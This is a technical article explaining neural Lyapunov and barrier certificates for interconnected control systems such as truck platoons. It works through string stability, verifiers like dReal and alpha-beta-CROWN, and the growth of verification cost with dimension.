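# Neural certificates for safety and stability in large interconnected control systems

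## Neural controllers, coupled systems and what a certificate proves

A neural certificate is a neural network used to prove that a machine under automatic control will settle where its designers want it, or that it will never enter a dangerous state. The proof is valid only after a computer program has checked that the network's output satisfies a short list of inequalities. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the underlying method in 1892. Engineers used to write the functions it requires by hand, and only recently began using neural networks for them.

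An interconnected system consists of many subsystems, and the behavior of each depends on the states of some of the others. Examples include inverters that feed a small power grid and drones in formation. The easiest to picture is a platoon, a column of trucks that drive close behind one another under automatic control. The short gaps cut air resistance, and experiments with heavy vehicles have shown fuel savings of up to ten percent (Besselink and Johansson, 2017, *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*).

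### A platoon as a control problem

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with outside influences, determines what happens next. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) uses three numbers for each truck: the gap to the truck in front, the gap to the truck behind, and its speed. Ten controlled trucks therefore have a joint state of thirty numbers.

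The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. If vᵢ is the speed of truck i, counting from the front, then the truck's front gap changes at the rate vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ and its rear gap at the rate vᵢ − vᵢ₊₁. Its speed changes at the rate of its acceleration, which is the only quantity its controller can set. The leading truck can drive freely within its limits, and the last truck keeps the total length of the column roughly constant. The trucks in between should spread out evenly, so each one's target is any state in which its front gap equals its rear gap.

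A controller maps measured states to control actions, and a neural controller is a neural network that does this. If the state x changes at the rate f(x, u) under the action u, and the controller picks u = π(x), then x changes at the rate f(x, π(x)). The resulting system, which runs without further input, is called the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. When a platoon of trucks is at equilibrium, the trucks keep moving, but their gaps and speeds stay constant.

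The coupling graph has one node per subsystem and an arrow from j to i if the state of j appears in the dynamics of i. In Zhang and colleagues' platoon, truck i has neighbours i − 1 and i + 1, so the graph is a line. Most large interconnected systems also have few arrows per node, and every method for certifying a hundred units at once depends on this sparsity.

Engineers usually train neural controllers by trial and error in a simulator, or by imitation of an older controller, and then test them in more simulation. Good test results are evidence, but they cover only the starting states and disturbances tested. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) likewise notes that conclusions from simulation testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover real operation.

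Two cases show what sampling can miss. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes how a team tried to verify a neural controller that steers one spacecraft towards another. Verification failed in many regions of the state space. Starting nearly at rest in one of these regions, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its goal and turned round only after many steps. The team changed the training reward and retrained the network. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) examined two networks that had learned to drive in a highway simulator, and mapped every unsafe action the networks could take within their formal model. They found numerous counterexamples and traced part of the problem to the simulator, which did not match the written specification of the driving task.

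Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that many verification tools follow the closed loop for a fixed time, often seconds, whereas the safety of cruise control must not depend on how long the trip is. Certificates remove the time limit because they replace a statement about whole trajectories with an inequality at each state.

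### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. Let x* be the target state. In continuous time, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give these conditions for a system that settles:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 at every other state x

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every other state x

The last line is the decrease condition. Its left side is the slope of V in the direction the closed loop moves, so evaluating it at a state requires no simulation.

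These conditions prove that the system converges to x* from any start close enough to it. Let c be a level such that the states with V ≤ c form a bounded set inside the region where the conditions hold. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. Along the trajectory V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were a positive number m, the trajectory would stay in the closed, bounded set of states with V between m and c, where V falls at some fixed rate r or faster. V would then drop below m within c/r seconds, which contradicts m being its limit. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at x*, the trajectory converges to x*.

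Digital controllers act in steps, and for them the decrease condition compares one step with the next. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ −κV(xₖ)

for some fixed κ > 0. The proof is shorter here: each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, and that product goes to zero.

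The conditions rarely hold everywhere, and a certificate usually covers only part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach the target. In discrete time, a state can also jump over a boundary that a continuous trajectory would have to cross. Yang and colleagues therefore take the states in a chosen box with V below some level, and also require that the next state from each of them lies in the box. In their small example, a point in the plane moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step, V is the squared distance to the origin, and the box is a square of side 2. Their conditions certify the whole square, while earlier methods, which took the largest level set that fits inside the box, certify only the inscribed disc, about 79 percent of the area.

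### One truck, with numbers

Let a single truck follow a leader that holds a constant speed, and let the controller set the follower's relative speed directly. The target gap is 15 metres. Write e for the gap error in units of ten metres, so that e = −0.5 means a gap of 10 metres and e = −1.5 means contact. Suppose the controller learned mostly from small errors, and its correction weakens and then reverses when errors are large:

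de/dt = −e + e³ (time in seconds).

For the candidate V = e², dV/dt = 2e(−e + e³) = −2e²(1 − e²). This is −0.375 at e = 0.5, and it is negative for every e between −1 and 1 except at the target, e = 0. All gaps between 5 and 25 metres therefore belong to the region of attraction. At e = −1.2, a gap of 3 metres, dV/dt is +1.27. The error changes at the rate 1.2 − 1.728 = −0.528, so the gap closes at more than 5 metres per second and the truck hits the leader. A thousand simulated runs from gaps between 6 and 24 metres would not have revealed this collision, because they would all have converged to the target gap.

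If the controller acts ten times a second, the error follows eₖ₊₁ = 0.9eₖ + 0.1eₖ³. For errors up to 0.9 in size, each step multiplies the error by at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981, and V by at most 0.981², or about 0.962, so the discrete condition holds with κ = 0.037. The condition also limits how long the error takes to shrink, so a truck that starts 9 metres off its target is within 1.4 metres of it after ten seconds.

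### Barrier functions

Stability is about arriving. Safety is about what happens on the way, and a barrier function h handles it by its sign. In the convention of Dawson and colleagues h is zero or negative on a set of states that contains every permitted start, and positive on every unsafe state. (Many authors reverse the signs.) The condition is

dh/dt ≤ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With the common choice α(h) = γh for a positive number γ, the inequality implies h(x(t)) ≤ h(x(0))e^(−γt). A trajectory that starts with h at or below zero keeps it there for all time and cannot reach the unsafe states. The discrete counterpart is h(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − γ)h(xₖ), with γ between 0 and 1.

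For the truck, take h = e² − 0.64, which is negative for gaps between 7 and 23 metres. At either edge of this range, dh/dt = −2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = −0.46, so the gap moves back inside. A truck that starts with a gap in this range therefore never touches the leader. The full condition holds with γ = 1 for all errors up to 0.9. Here h is V minus a constant, and any Lyapunov function yields barrier functions in the same way.

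Neither certificate replaces the other. A controller that did nothing would leave a truck at a gap of 8 metres forever, and the barrier condition would hold throughout the band even though the truck never reached 15 metres. For a heavier, more realistic truck, V includes speed as well as gap error, and it can fall steadily while the gap passes through zero, unless the designer has chosen a level set that excludes contact.

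### Stable trucks in an unstable column

So far nothing has disturbed the truck. Wind, slopes and measurement errors do, and input-to-state stability (ISS) is the standard way to include them. It combines convergence from any starting state with robustness to outside disturbances, as Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, puts it. In symbols, with d for the disturbance,

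|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far).

The term β fades to zero with time. The function γ, which is unrelated to the constant in the barrier condition, is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance. Close to the target, where e³ is negligible, the truck example above reduces to eₖ₊₁ = 0.9eₖ + dₖ. If disturbances shift the gap by up to 10 centimetres per step, their effects add up to at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 metre, so the truck settles to within a metre of its target and stays there.

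In a platoon, the main disturbance on each truck comes from the truck in front, so it is not enough for each truck to be stable on its own. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one truck to the next. The stability of a single truck is called local or internal stability, and *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) lists it and string stability as separate design goals.

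A simple controller shows how they come apart. Let each truck look only ahead and aim for the speed g/T, where g is its gap and T is the time gap it wants to keep. Its actual speed approaches that aim with a relaxation time τ:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ/T − vᵢ)/τ.

If the truck ahead holds its speed, the error dies out for any positive τ and T. But suppose the truck ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular wave of angular frequency ω. Substituting the wave into the equations gives the ratio of the follower's speed swing to the leader's:

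1 / √(1 + T(T − 2τ)ω² + τ²T²ω⁴).

This ratio stays at or below 1 at every frequency exactly when T ≥ 2τ, that is, when the time gap is at least twice the relaxation time. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) derives the same condition from a general formula.

With τ and T both at one second, the worst wave has a period of about nine seconds and grows by a factor of 1.155 per truck. The growth is hardly noticeable from one truck to the next, but the swing reaches 4.2 times the original at the tenth follower and nearly 18 times at the twentieth. Doubling the time gap to two seconds ends the growth, but at 80 kilometres per hour it also widens each gap from 22 to 44 metres, which defeats much of the platoon's purpose.

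Besselink and Johansson recall an older result that no linear controller can both damp disturbances and hold a constant distance if it measures only the vehicle ahead. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) allows overshoots to grow in return for small gaps, and uses the growth in demand on engine and brakes to estimate how long a platoon can be.

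Ordinary cars show the effect too. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models from the 2018 model year over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a model to each car's cruise control, and all seven were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following settings. They then tested seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, until the last fell below 25 miles per hour and its cruise control handed over to the driver. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute such results to manufacturers favouring a smooth ride, and therefore a slow response.

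Usage of the term varies. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) distinguishes a strict form, in which every vehicle damps the disturbance, from a weak form, in which the disturbance may grow within the platoon as long as it has shrunk by the end.

ISS on its own does not exclude growth down the line. The column with the factor 1.155 is ISS at any fixed length, because each truck settles once the truck ahead has settled. Only the bound gets worse with each truck added. At the hundredth follower the linear model predicts a swing more than 1.7 million times the original, which in practice means a pile-up long before. Scalable ISS (sISS) closes this loophole. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, define it for discrete time: at every step k,

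maxᵢ |xᵢ,ₖ| ≤ β(maxᵢ |xᵢ,₀|, k) + μ(maxᵢ ‖dᵢ‖),

where the functions β and μ must not depend on the number of subsystems, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the largest disturbance that ever hits subsystem i. *Scalability in nonlinear network systems affected by delays and disturbances* (2020) has a continuous-time version and likewise names validity for every system size as the difference from classic ISS. Zhou and colleagues treat sISS as the formal meaning of string stability. Strictly, it puts a common ceiling on all errors, and a disturbance may still grow across a few trucks underneath it.

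For a platoon in which each truck reacts only to its predecessor, Besselink and Johansson prove a sufficient condition that can be checked one truck at a time. Suppose each truck's peak error is at most 0.8 times that of the truck ahead, plus an amount D from its own starting error and disturbances. Then no truck's error exceeds D(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5D, however many trucks the platoon has. With a factor of 1 or more, the sum grows without limit as trucks are added. Coupling graphs with loops need a more general rule, the small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the subsystems can increase one another's errors.

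### Why the certificate is a neural network

For one truck, the guess V = e² worked at once. Dawson and colleagues write that finding a certificate by hand takes a good deal of intuition and luck even in the best case, since somebody has to guess both the form of the function and its coefficients. Sum-of-squares programming instead searches automatically for a polynomial V and proves its inequalities by rewriting them as sums of squares. It needs polynomial dynamics and scales poorly with the number of state variables. A microgrid's dynamics are not polynomial, because the power flowing between two inverters depends on the sine of a difference of angles. A neural controller usually makes the closed-loop dynamics non-polynomial too.

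A neural network needs no guess of this kind. Its designers sample many states, compute by how much the decrease condition fails at each, and adjust the weights until the failures vanish. The form of the network can settle some of the conditions in advance. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, R a matrix that training adjusts and ε a small positive number. The first term is never negative and vanishes at the target, and the second is positive everywhere else. So V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, and only the decrease condition remains in doubt. Zhang and colleagues keep each network small by training one function per truck, with three inputs, instead of a single certificate for the joint state.

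Training produces a candidate certificate. It satisfies the inequalities at the sampled states, perhaps with a margin, but may violate them between samples. Yang and colleagues say that certificates based on sampled data alone work well in practice but give no formal guarantee. A verifier is a program that either proves an inequality over a whole region or returns a state that violates it. The candidate becomes a verified certificate once a verifier has proved the inequalities over the entire region, and the computation this requires rises steeply with the number of state variables. For the single truck, e² passes at every sample with an error of up to 0.9, but a verifier that checks all errors up to 1.5 can return e = −1.2 as a violation.

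That state exposes a real fault in the controller, but a violation does not always mean the controller is faulty. It shows only that this V proves nothing there, and a different V might succeed with the same controller. For example, a truck with momentum may overshoot its target a little before it settles. The squared error e² then rises each time the error passes through zero, although nothing is wrong with the truck.

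### What a verified certificate covers

A verified certificate is a theorem about particular equations on a particular region. Zhou and colleagues assume bounded ranges for all states and disturbances because a verifier needs a finite region to search. The theorem does not apply if a gust exceeds the assumed range or a truck starts outside the region.

A harder problem is that often nobody knows the equations exactly. Zhou and colleagues fit a surrogate model, a second neural network that predicts each subsystem's next state from data, and verify the certificate on that. A decrease condition that holds for the surrogate need not hold for the true system, so they require a stronger decrease, with a margin large enough to cover the worst difference between the two. To compute the margin, they measure the surrogate's error on a grid of states and add an allowance for the space between grid points.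 The allowance depends on how sharply the true dynamics can change, a number they take as known from physics. If that number is too low, the proof holds only for the surrogate.

Car tests by Gunter and colleagues give an idea of how large such differences can be. Their fitted model closely reproduced the behaviour of a single following car. For the column of eight cars, it predicted that the last would slow to a little under 34 miles per hour, but in the experiment that car fell below 25. A correct bound on the model's slowdown could therefore have been too optimistic for the real cars.

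## How a neural certificate is checked, and why the cost grows with dimension

Suppose the engineers have settled on a model and a bounded region. Let g(x) be the state one step after x under the controller, and write

D(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x).

The decrease condition holds at x exactly when D(x) ≤ 0. The region contains infinitely many states, so a verifier must check many of them at once.

### A finite grid with a margin

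The simplest method evaluates D on a grid of states and uses a limit on how fast D can change to bound its value between grid points. That limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that |D(x) − D(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two states x and y in the region.

Let the grid have spacing s along each of n axes. The states farthest from the grid lie at the centres of its cells, half a spacing away along every axis, so their distance to the nearest grid point is √(n(s/2)²) = s√n/2. If p is the grid point nearest to x, then D(x) ≤ D(p) + Ls√n/2. The decrease condition therefore holds at every state if

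D(p) ≤ −Ls√n/2 at every grid point p.

If V has Lipschitz constant L_V and the closed loop has Lipschitz constant L_g, then L = L_V(L_g + 1 − κ) is large enough, though it is often much larger than necessary.

For the truck that corrects its gap ten times a second, with V = e² and κ = 0, D(e) = −0.19e² + 0.18e⁴ + 0.01e⁶. Its slope never exceeds 0.22 for errors up to 0.9. Grid points 0.016 apart, or 16 centimetres of gap, require a margin of 0.22 × 0.008 = 0.00176. D stays at or below −0.00188 between e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, which meets this margin, so checking 51 grid points on each side of the target proves the decrease for every error between 1 and 9 metres.

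They prove nothing within a metre of the target. D is zero at the target, which leaves no room for a margin, and the grid must be very fine close to it. Covering errors down to 10 centimetres with the same argument takes more than 10,000 points. Other verifiers have similar trouble near the target and usually exclude a small neighbourhood of it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves out a small level set of V and proves that trajectories enter it and stay there.

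The same argument gives the margin that Zhou and colleagues add for the error of their surrogate model. Let L_true and L_surrogate be the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the surrogate, and ε̂ the largest error on a grid whose cells have diagonal |Δ|. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

ε = ε̂ + ½(L_true + L_surrogate)|Δ|.

An error of ε in the next state changes V by at most L_V ε, so a margin of that size is enough.

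### Ten vehicles at once, or one at a time

Suppose ten vehicles each have two states, such as gap error and speed error. Their joint state has 20 dimensions, so a grid with 10 points per axis has 10²⁰ points. A computer that evaluates a billion points per second would need more than 3,000 years to cover the grid. Adding an eleventh vehicle would multiply the number of points by 100.

If the condition instead involves only one vehicle, one neighbour and one disturbance, it has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 dimensions, and the grid has 10⁵ points. The same computer checks them in a ten-thousandth of a second, and ten such checks, one per vehicle, cover a million points. Zhou and colleagues verify local inequalities like this one, then use a small-gain condition to derive a statement about the whole platoon.

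Using ten points per axis in both cases understates how many points the large query needs, because the margin contains the factor √n, which is twice as large in 20 dimensions as in 5. To keep the same margin with the same L, the joint grid needs half the spacing, or about 20 points per axis, which gives 20²⁰ points in total, roughly 10²⁶.

Few people verify certificates on plain grids. Better methods concentrate on the areas where the inequality is close to failing. This makes them far faster, but they all still have to cover the whole region.

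### Solvers that search for a violation

A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample to the decrease condition, which is a state in the region with D(x) > 0. If it shows that none exists, the condition is proved. Most of the earlier work on continuous-time systems used dReal, a solver that accepts sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. dReal keeps an interval for each variable, discards intervals that cannot contain a violation, and splits those that remain.

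Computers cannot decide every such question about real numbers exactly, so dReal has a precision parameter δ that the user chooses. If dReal answers "unsatisfiable", it has proved that no violation exists. "δ-satisfiable" means only that some state satisfies the inequalities describing a violation once they are loosened by δ, so the violation may not be real. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) states that dReal is guaranteed to find the proof if no state satisfies even the loosened inequalities. For the truck with errors between 0.1 and 0.9, D never rises above −0.00188, so dReal must find the proof with δ = 0.001. With δ = 0.01, it may report e = 0.1 as a violation, although the condition holds there.

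Marabou is a solver built for neural networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and the solver can use linear programming to check exactly for a violation. A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of settings, so the solver searches them as a tree and prunes branches that cannot contain a violation. Mixed-integer programming works similarly, with a 0–1 variable for each unit.

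The dynamics must then be piecewise linear as well. A quadrotor's dynamics are not, because they contain sines and cosines of its tilt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a Lyapunov benchmark that avoids this problem by approximating the quadrotor's dynamics with a shallow ReLU network. A proof on this benchmark applies to the quadrotor only with a bound on the approximation error, like that of Zhou and colleagues.

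### Bounds on whole boxes

The program α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed upper bound on D over a box of states. If the bound is zero or less, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and bounds D on each half. This procedure is called branch and bound.

The single-truck example shows how much the check depends on the quality of the bounds. In continuous time, its condition is dV/dt = −2e² + 2e⁴ < 0. For errors between 0.5 and 0.9, plain interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. −2e² is at most −0.5 and 2e⁴ is at most 1.31, so the sum is at most 0.81. This bound is too loose to prove that dV/dt is negative, because it combines the e² of a small error with the e⁴ of a large one. Cutting the interval in half tightens the bounds. From 0.5 to 0.7 the bound is −0.02, which proves the condition there. The half from 0.7 to 0.9 needs two more rounds of cuts,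 and the proof is complete after checking seven intervals in all.

Linear bounds are tighter because they account for both terms containing the same e. On the same interval, −2e² lies below its tangent at 0.7, which is −2.8e + 0.98, and 2e⁴ lies below the straight line through its end points, roughly 2.97e − 1.36. The sum of the two lines, 0.17e − 0.38, is negative throughout, so one step proves the condition on the whole interval.

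*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how the program bounds a network's output. If the input z to a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the unit's output is bounded above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by the line αz, where the program can choose any α from 0 to 1. Starting at the output, the program replaces each operation with its linear bounds and substitutes backwards until it has a single linear bound in terms of the state. The worst case of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so the final step is trivial. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

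Lyapunov conditions have to be reworded because the program accepts only boxes, while the certified region is a level set of V. The program must prove that at every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or D(x) ≤ 0 and the next state lies in the box. States outside the level set therefore pass automatically. Before attempting a proof, the program briefly searches for a violation with gradient steps. A run ends with a proof, a violation or a time-out, and after a time-out it remains unknown whether the certificate is valid.

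Branch and bound needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid has points because it adapts its cuts to the problem. A region where D is far below zero may need only one large box, while boxes near the edge of the level set become tiny. One common rule cuts the axis along which the linear bound varies most, so a state variable that hardly affects D is rarely cut. But if a box must be halved along every axis to make its bound tight enough, it becomes 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 in five dimensions and about a million in twenty.

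Better bounds reduce the number of boxes along each axis without changing that exponent. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, bound the second and third derivatives of their networks and verify through Taylor expansions. The boxes can be much larger when the error shrinks with the square of their width rather than with the width itself. For a tolerance of 0.001, with constants near one, each axis needs about 32 boxes instead of 1,000. In six dimensions, that is still about a billion boxes if every axis needs 32. Wei and colleagues test the method on six systems, including a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane.

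### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which can be shown by turning a logic puzzle into a network. A puzzle with n yes/no variables and m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", becomes a network with one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The network's output is a sum of n + m terms, each at most 1. Each variable contributes |2xᵢ − 1|, which two ReLU units can compute and which reaches 1 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. Each clause contributes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's inputs, with 1 − xᵢ in place of xᵢ wherever the clause has a "not". This term reaches 1 only if s is at least 1, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that the clause is true. The output can therefore reach n + m exactly when some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n + m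 could also decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do this for every puzzle.

So nobody should expect a verifier that runs in polynomial time on all networks. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and designers can train networks to be so. The result also does not rule out large proofs for systems with special structure.

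The construction uses one input per state variable. With two inputs, a single layer of 30 ReLU units divides the plane into at most 466 pieces, and the network is linear on each. With 20 inputs, the same number of units can divide the space into more than a billion pieces. An exact check may go through every piece when there are few state variables, but adding variables can greatly increase the number of pieces even if the number of units stays the same.

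Sum-of-squares programming also scales poorly with dimension, although it does not divide the state space into boxes. To show that a polynomial such as −dV/dt is never negative, the method writes it as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the state variables, and searches for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. If V has degree 4 and the dynamics are cubic, −dV/dt has degree 6, and z contains all products up to degree 3. With five variables, z has 56 entries and Q has 1,596 unknowns. With twenty, z has 1,771 entries and Q has about 1.6 million unknowns. For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial rather than exponential, but the semidefinite program that finds Q still becomes too large in practice, and a more accurate V needs a higher degree. Liu and colleagues judge their 20-dimensional network of coupled oscillators to be beyond the reach of both satisfiability solvers and semidefinite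 programming when these treat it as one block.

### Training against counterexamples

When a verifier finds a violation, designers can use it as a training example. This is the basis of counterexample-guided training, which Yang and colleagues carry out roughly as follows.

1. Start with a small box around the target, a controller network and a candidate V.
2. Estimate a level ρ for V. Sample points on the surface of the box, move them downhill in V, and multiply the lowest value found by a factor chosen in advance.
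3. Sample states inside the box and move each by gradient steps towards the largest violation. States with V ≥ ρ count as satisfied.
4. Add the states found to the training set, and adjust the controller and V together to reduce the violations at all states collected so far. Extra terms in the training objective reward a larger certified region and penalise large weights, which would make verification harder.
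5. Repeat, with a gradually larger box, until the gradient search finds no more violations.
6. Run the verifier on the result, and search by bisection for the largest ρ it can prove.

Earlier groups ran a slow solver to find each new counterexample. Yang and colleagues found that the fast gradient search was enough to guide training, so they needed to run the slow verifier only at the end. If the verifier finds a violation, training can resume, but this loop is not guaranteed to finish.

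Training can fix the single truck's violation at e = −1.2 either by lowering ρ to 1, which puts this state outside the certified region, or by changing the controller so that it corrects large errors properly, which keeps the region large.

The loop also needs good initial training. Li and colleagues use a two-stage procedure that first trains on states chosen from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and only then switches to counterexamples. On the cart-pole system, every run of the full procedure ended in a verified certificate, while no run did when the first stage was removed.

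The loop also trains on points, while the verifier works on boxes. Even when D is negative at every point of a box, the computed bound may be positive, and the verifier then has to keep splitting the box. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the bounds themselves in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their training set consists of boxes that cover the region, and each round splits the boxes that still fail. The verifier later starts from the same subdivision. Training takes longer this way on most of their systems, but the resulting networks are much quicker to verify.

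### How far single certificates have come

Dai and colleagues set out much of this programme in 2021, in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and verified them by mixed-integer programming, which required a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics. In 2024, Yang and colleagues removed the need for that approximation by using α,β-CROWN. Their largest example is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and senses the ground only through a simple distance sensor. Its certificate depends on eight variables, four for the motion and four for the errors in the estimated state, and the proof took 8.9 hours. They report that other groups using exact solvers had handled two dimensions in several cases and four for a cart with a pole.

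Shi and colleagues verified the same eight-dimensional task in 0.8 hours, for a region 164 times as large. The table gives their results for six systems. The box counts exclude the boxes left over from training, which numbered 20 million for the largest system. The last column is the estimated volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the box they searched.

| System | Dimensions | Boxes examined | Time | Certified share of the box |
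|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 12 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 14,196 | 2.2 s | 79% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 41 million | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 154 million | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The number of boxes depends on more than dimension. Both pendulums have the same two state variables, but the weak motor raises the number a thousandfold. But going from four dimensions to eight multiplies it by about 150,000. Without the subdivision from training, the verifier had not finished the largest system after 12 hours. The share in the last column shrinks partly because of geometry, since even a ball that touches every face of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 percent of it. Still, a certificate for a thousandth of the box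 leaves out most of the states the designers had in mind.

Continuous-time systems are harder for α,β-CROWN because dV/dt multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and straight lines approximate products poorly. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the program to bound such gradients. The proof for a two-dimensional oscillator took 4 seconds, while dReal took almost 11 hours. The cart with a pole took 21 hours, compared with seconds in the table, partly because Li and colleagues certified a region more than 200 times as large. dReal returned no answer for this system.

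For the planar quadrotor, which has six dimensions, verification took more than two days of computing and proved a much weaker statement, that trajectories starting in a certain level set never leave it. The verifier had to cover only a very thin shell around that set, and the proof does not show that the quadrotor settles at its target. For a quadrotor that moves freely in space, which has twelve dimensions, the only evidence came from simulation. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but a longer gradient search often found states that violate the decrease condition.

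Certificates are no easier to check for systems with random disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) treats such systems, and its bound-based training produced certificates in three to five dimensions. A sampling method reached ten dimensions, but its guarantee holds with a stated confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, while the bound-based guarantee is a proof. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still called scalability the central obstacle. They write that solvers that split cases cannot handle large networks, and that programs that only propagate bounds lose too much precision. Their own verifier combines case splitting with bound propagation and follows the closed loop over several steps.

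### Barrier functions

Barrier functions lead to the same kind of query, but in some versions the condition on dh/dt has to hold only where h = 0, because a trajectory can become unsafe only by crossing that surface. The surface has one fewer dimension than the state space, though the verifier first has to find it.

If h is a ReLU network, an exact check is possible. The network is linear on each of its pieces, so its gradient there is constant, and the verifier can check the pieces that touch the surface h = 0 one by one. It also has to handle the edges between pieces, where h has no gradient. If the verifier can also handle the dynamics exactly on each piece, the check gives no false alarms from loose bounds. The check takes longer as the number of pieces grows, and that number increases with the number of units and, as the count above shows, very steeply with the number of state variables.

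Bounds on derivatives avoid this enumeration and also work for smooth networks. The simplest version computes a fixed range for each component of ∇h over a box. A symbolic bound instead encloses each component between two linear functions of the state, and so remembers how the gradient and the dynamics vary together. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends the linear bounds of the CROWN family to gradients in this way. For the product of gradient and dynamics it uses McCormick's inequalities. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

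ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀,

which is linear in a and b. Together with its counterpart at the upper ends of the two ranges, this bound is off by at most a quarter of the product of the two widths. Halving both ranges makes it four times as accurate.

Barrier certificates can also be trained on bounds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the training loss from guaranteed enclosures of all unsafe states, all starting states and the surface between them, where h is zero. Once the loss reaches zero, the certificate is proved without a separate verification step. To enclose the surface, the method splits the state space and discards the parts where h cannot be zero, so branch and bound happens during training.

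The largest single certificates by far are barrier functions for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic network, for instance, more cars on one road now never mean fewer cars anywhere a moment later. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified two such systems, an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. If a function h also never falls when a state variable rises, its largest value at the next step, over a box of states and inputs, occurs at the box's upper corner. One call to the simulator at that corner therefore covers the whole box exactly, with no margin and no Lipschitz constant. Under an assumption on how the boxes divide the space, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number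 of state variables.

The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. Congestion meets this condition, but a collision between two trucks, with their positions as state variables, does not, because moving the front truck forward raises a variable and removes the danger. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which extends the method to more systems. However, the larger system may allow motions that the original cannot make, which makes safety harder to prove.

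### Splitting the network, or checking on the road

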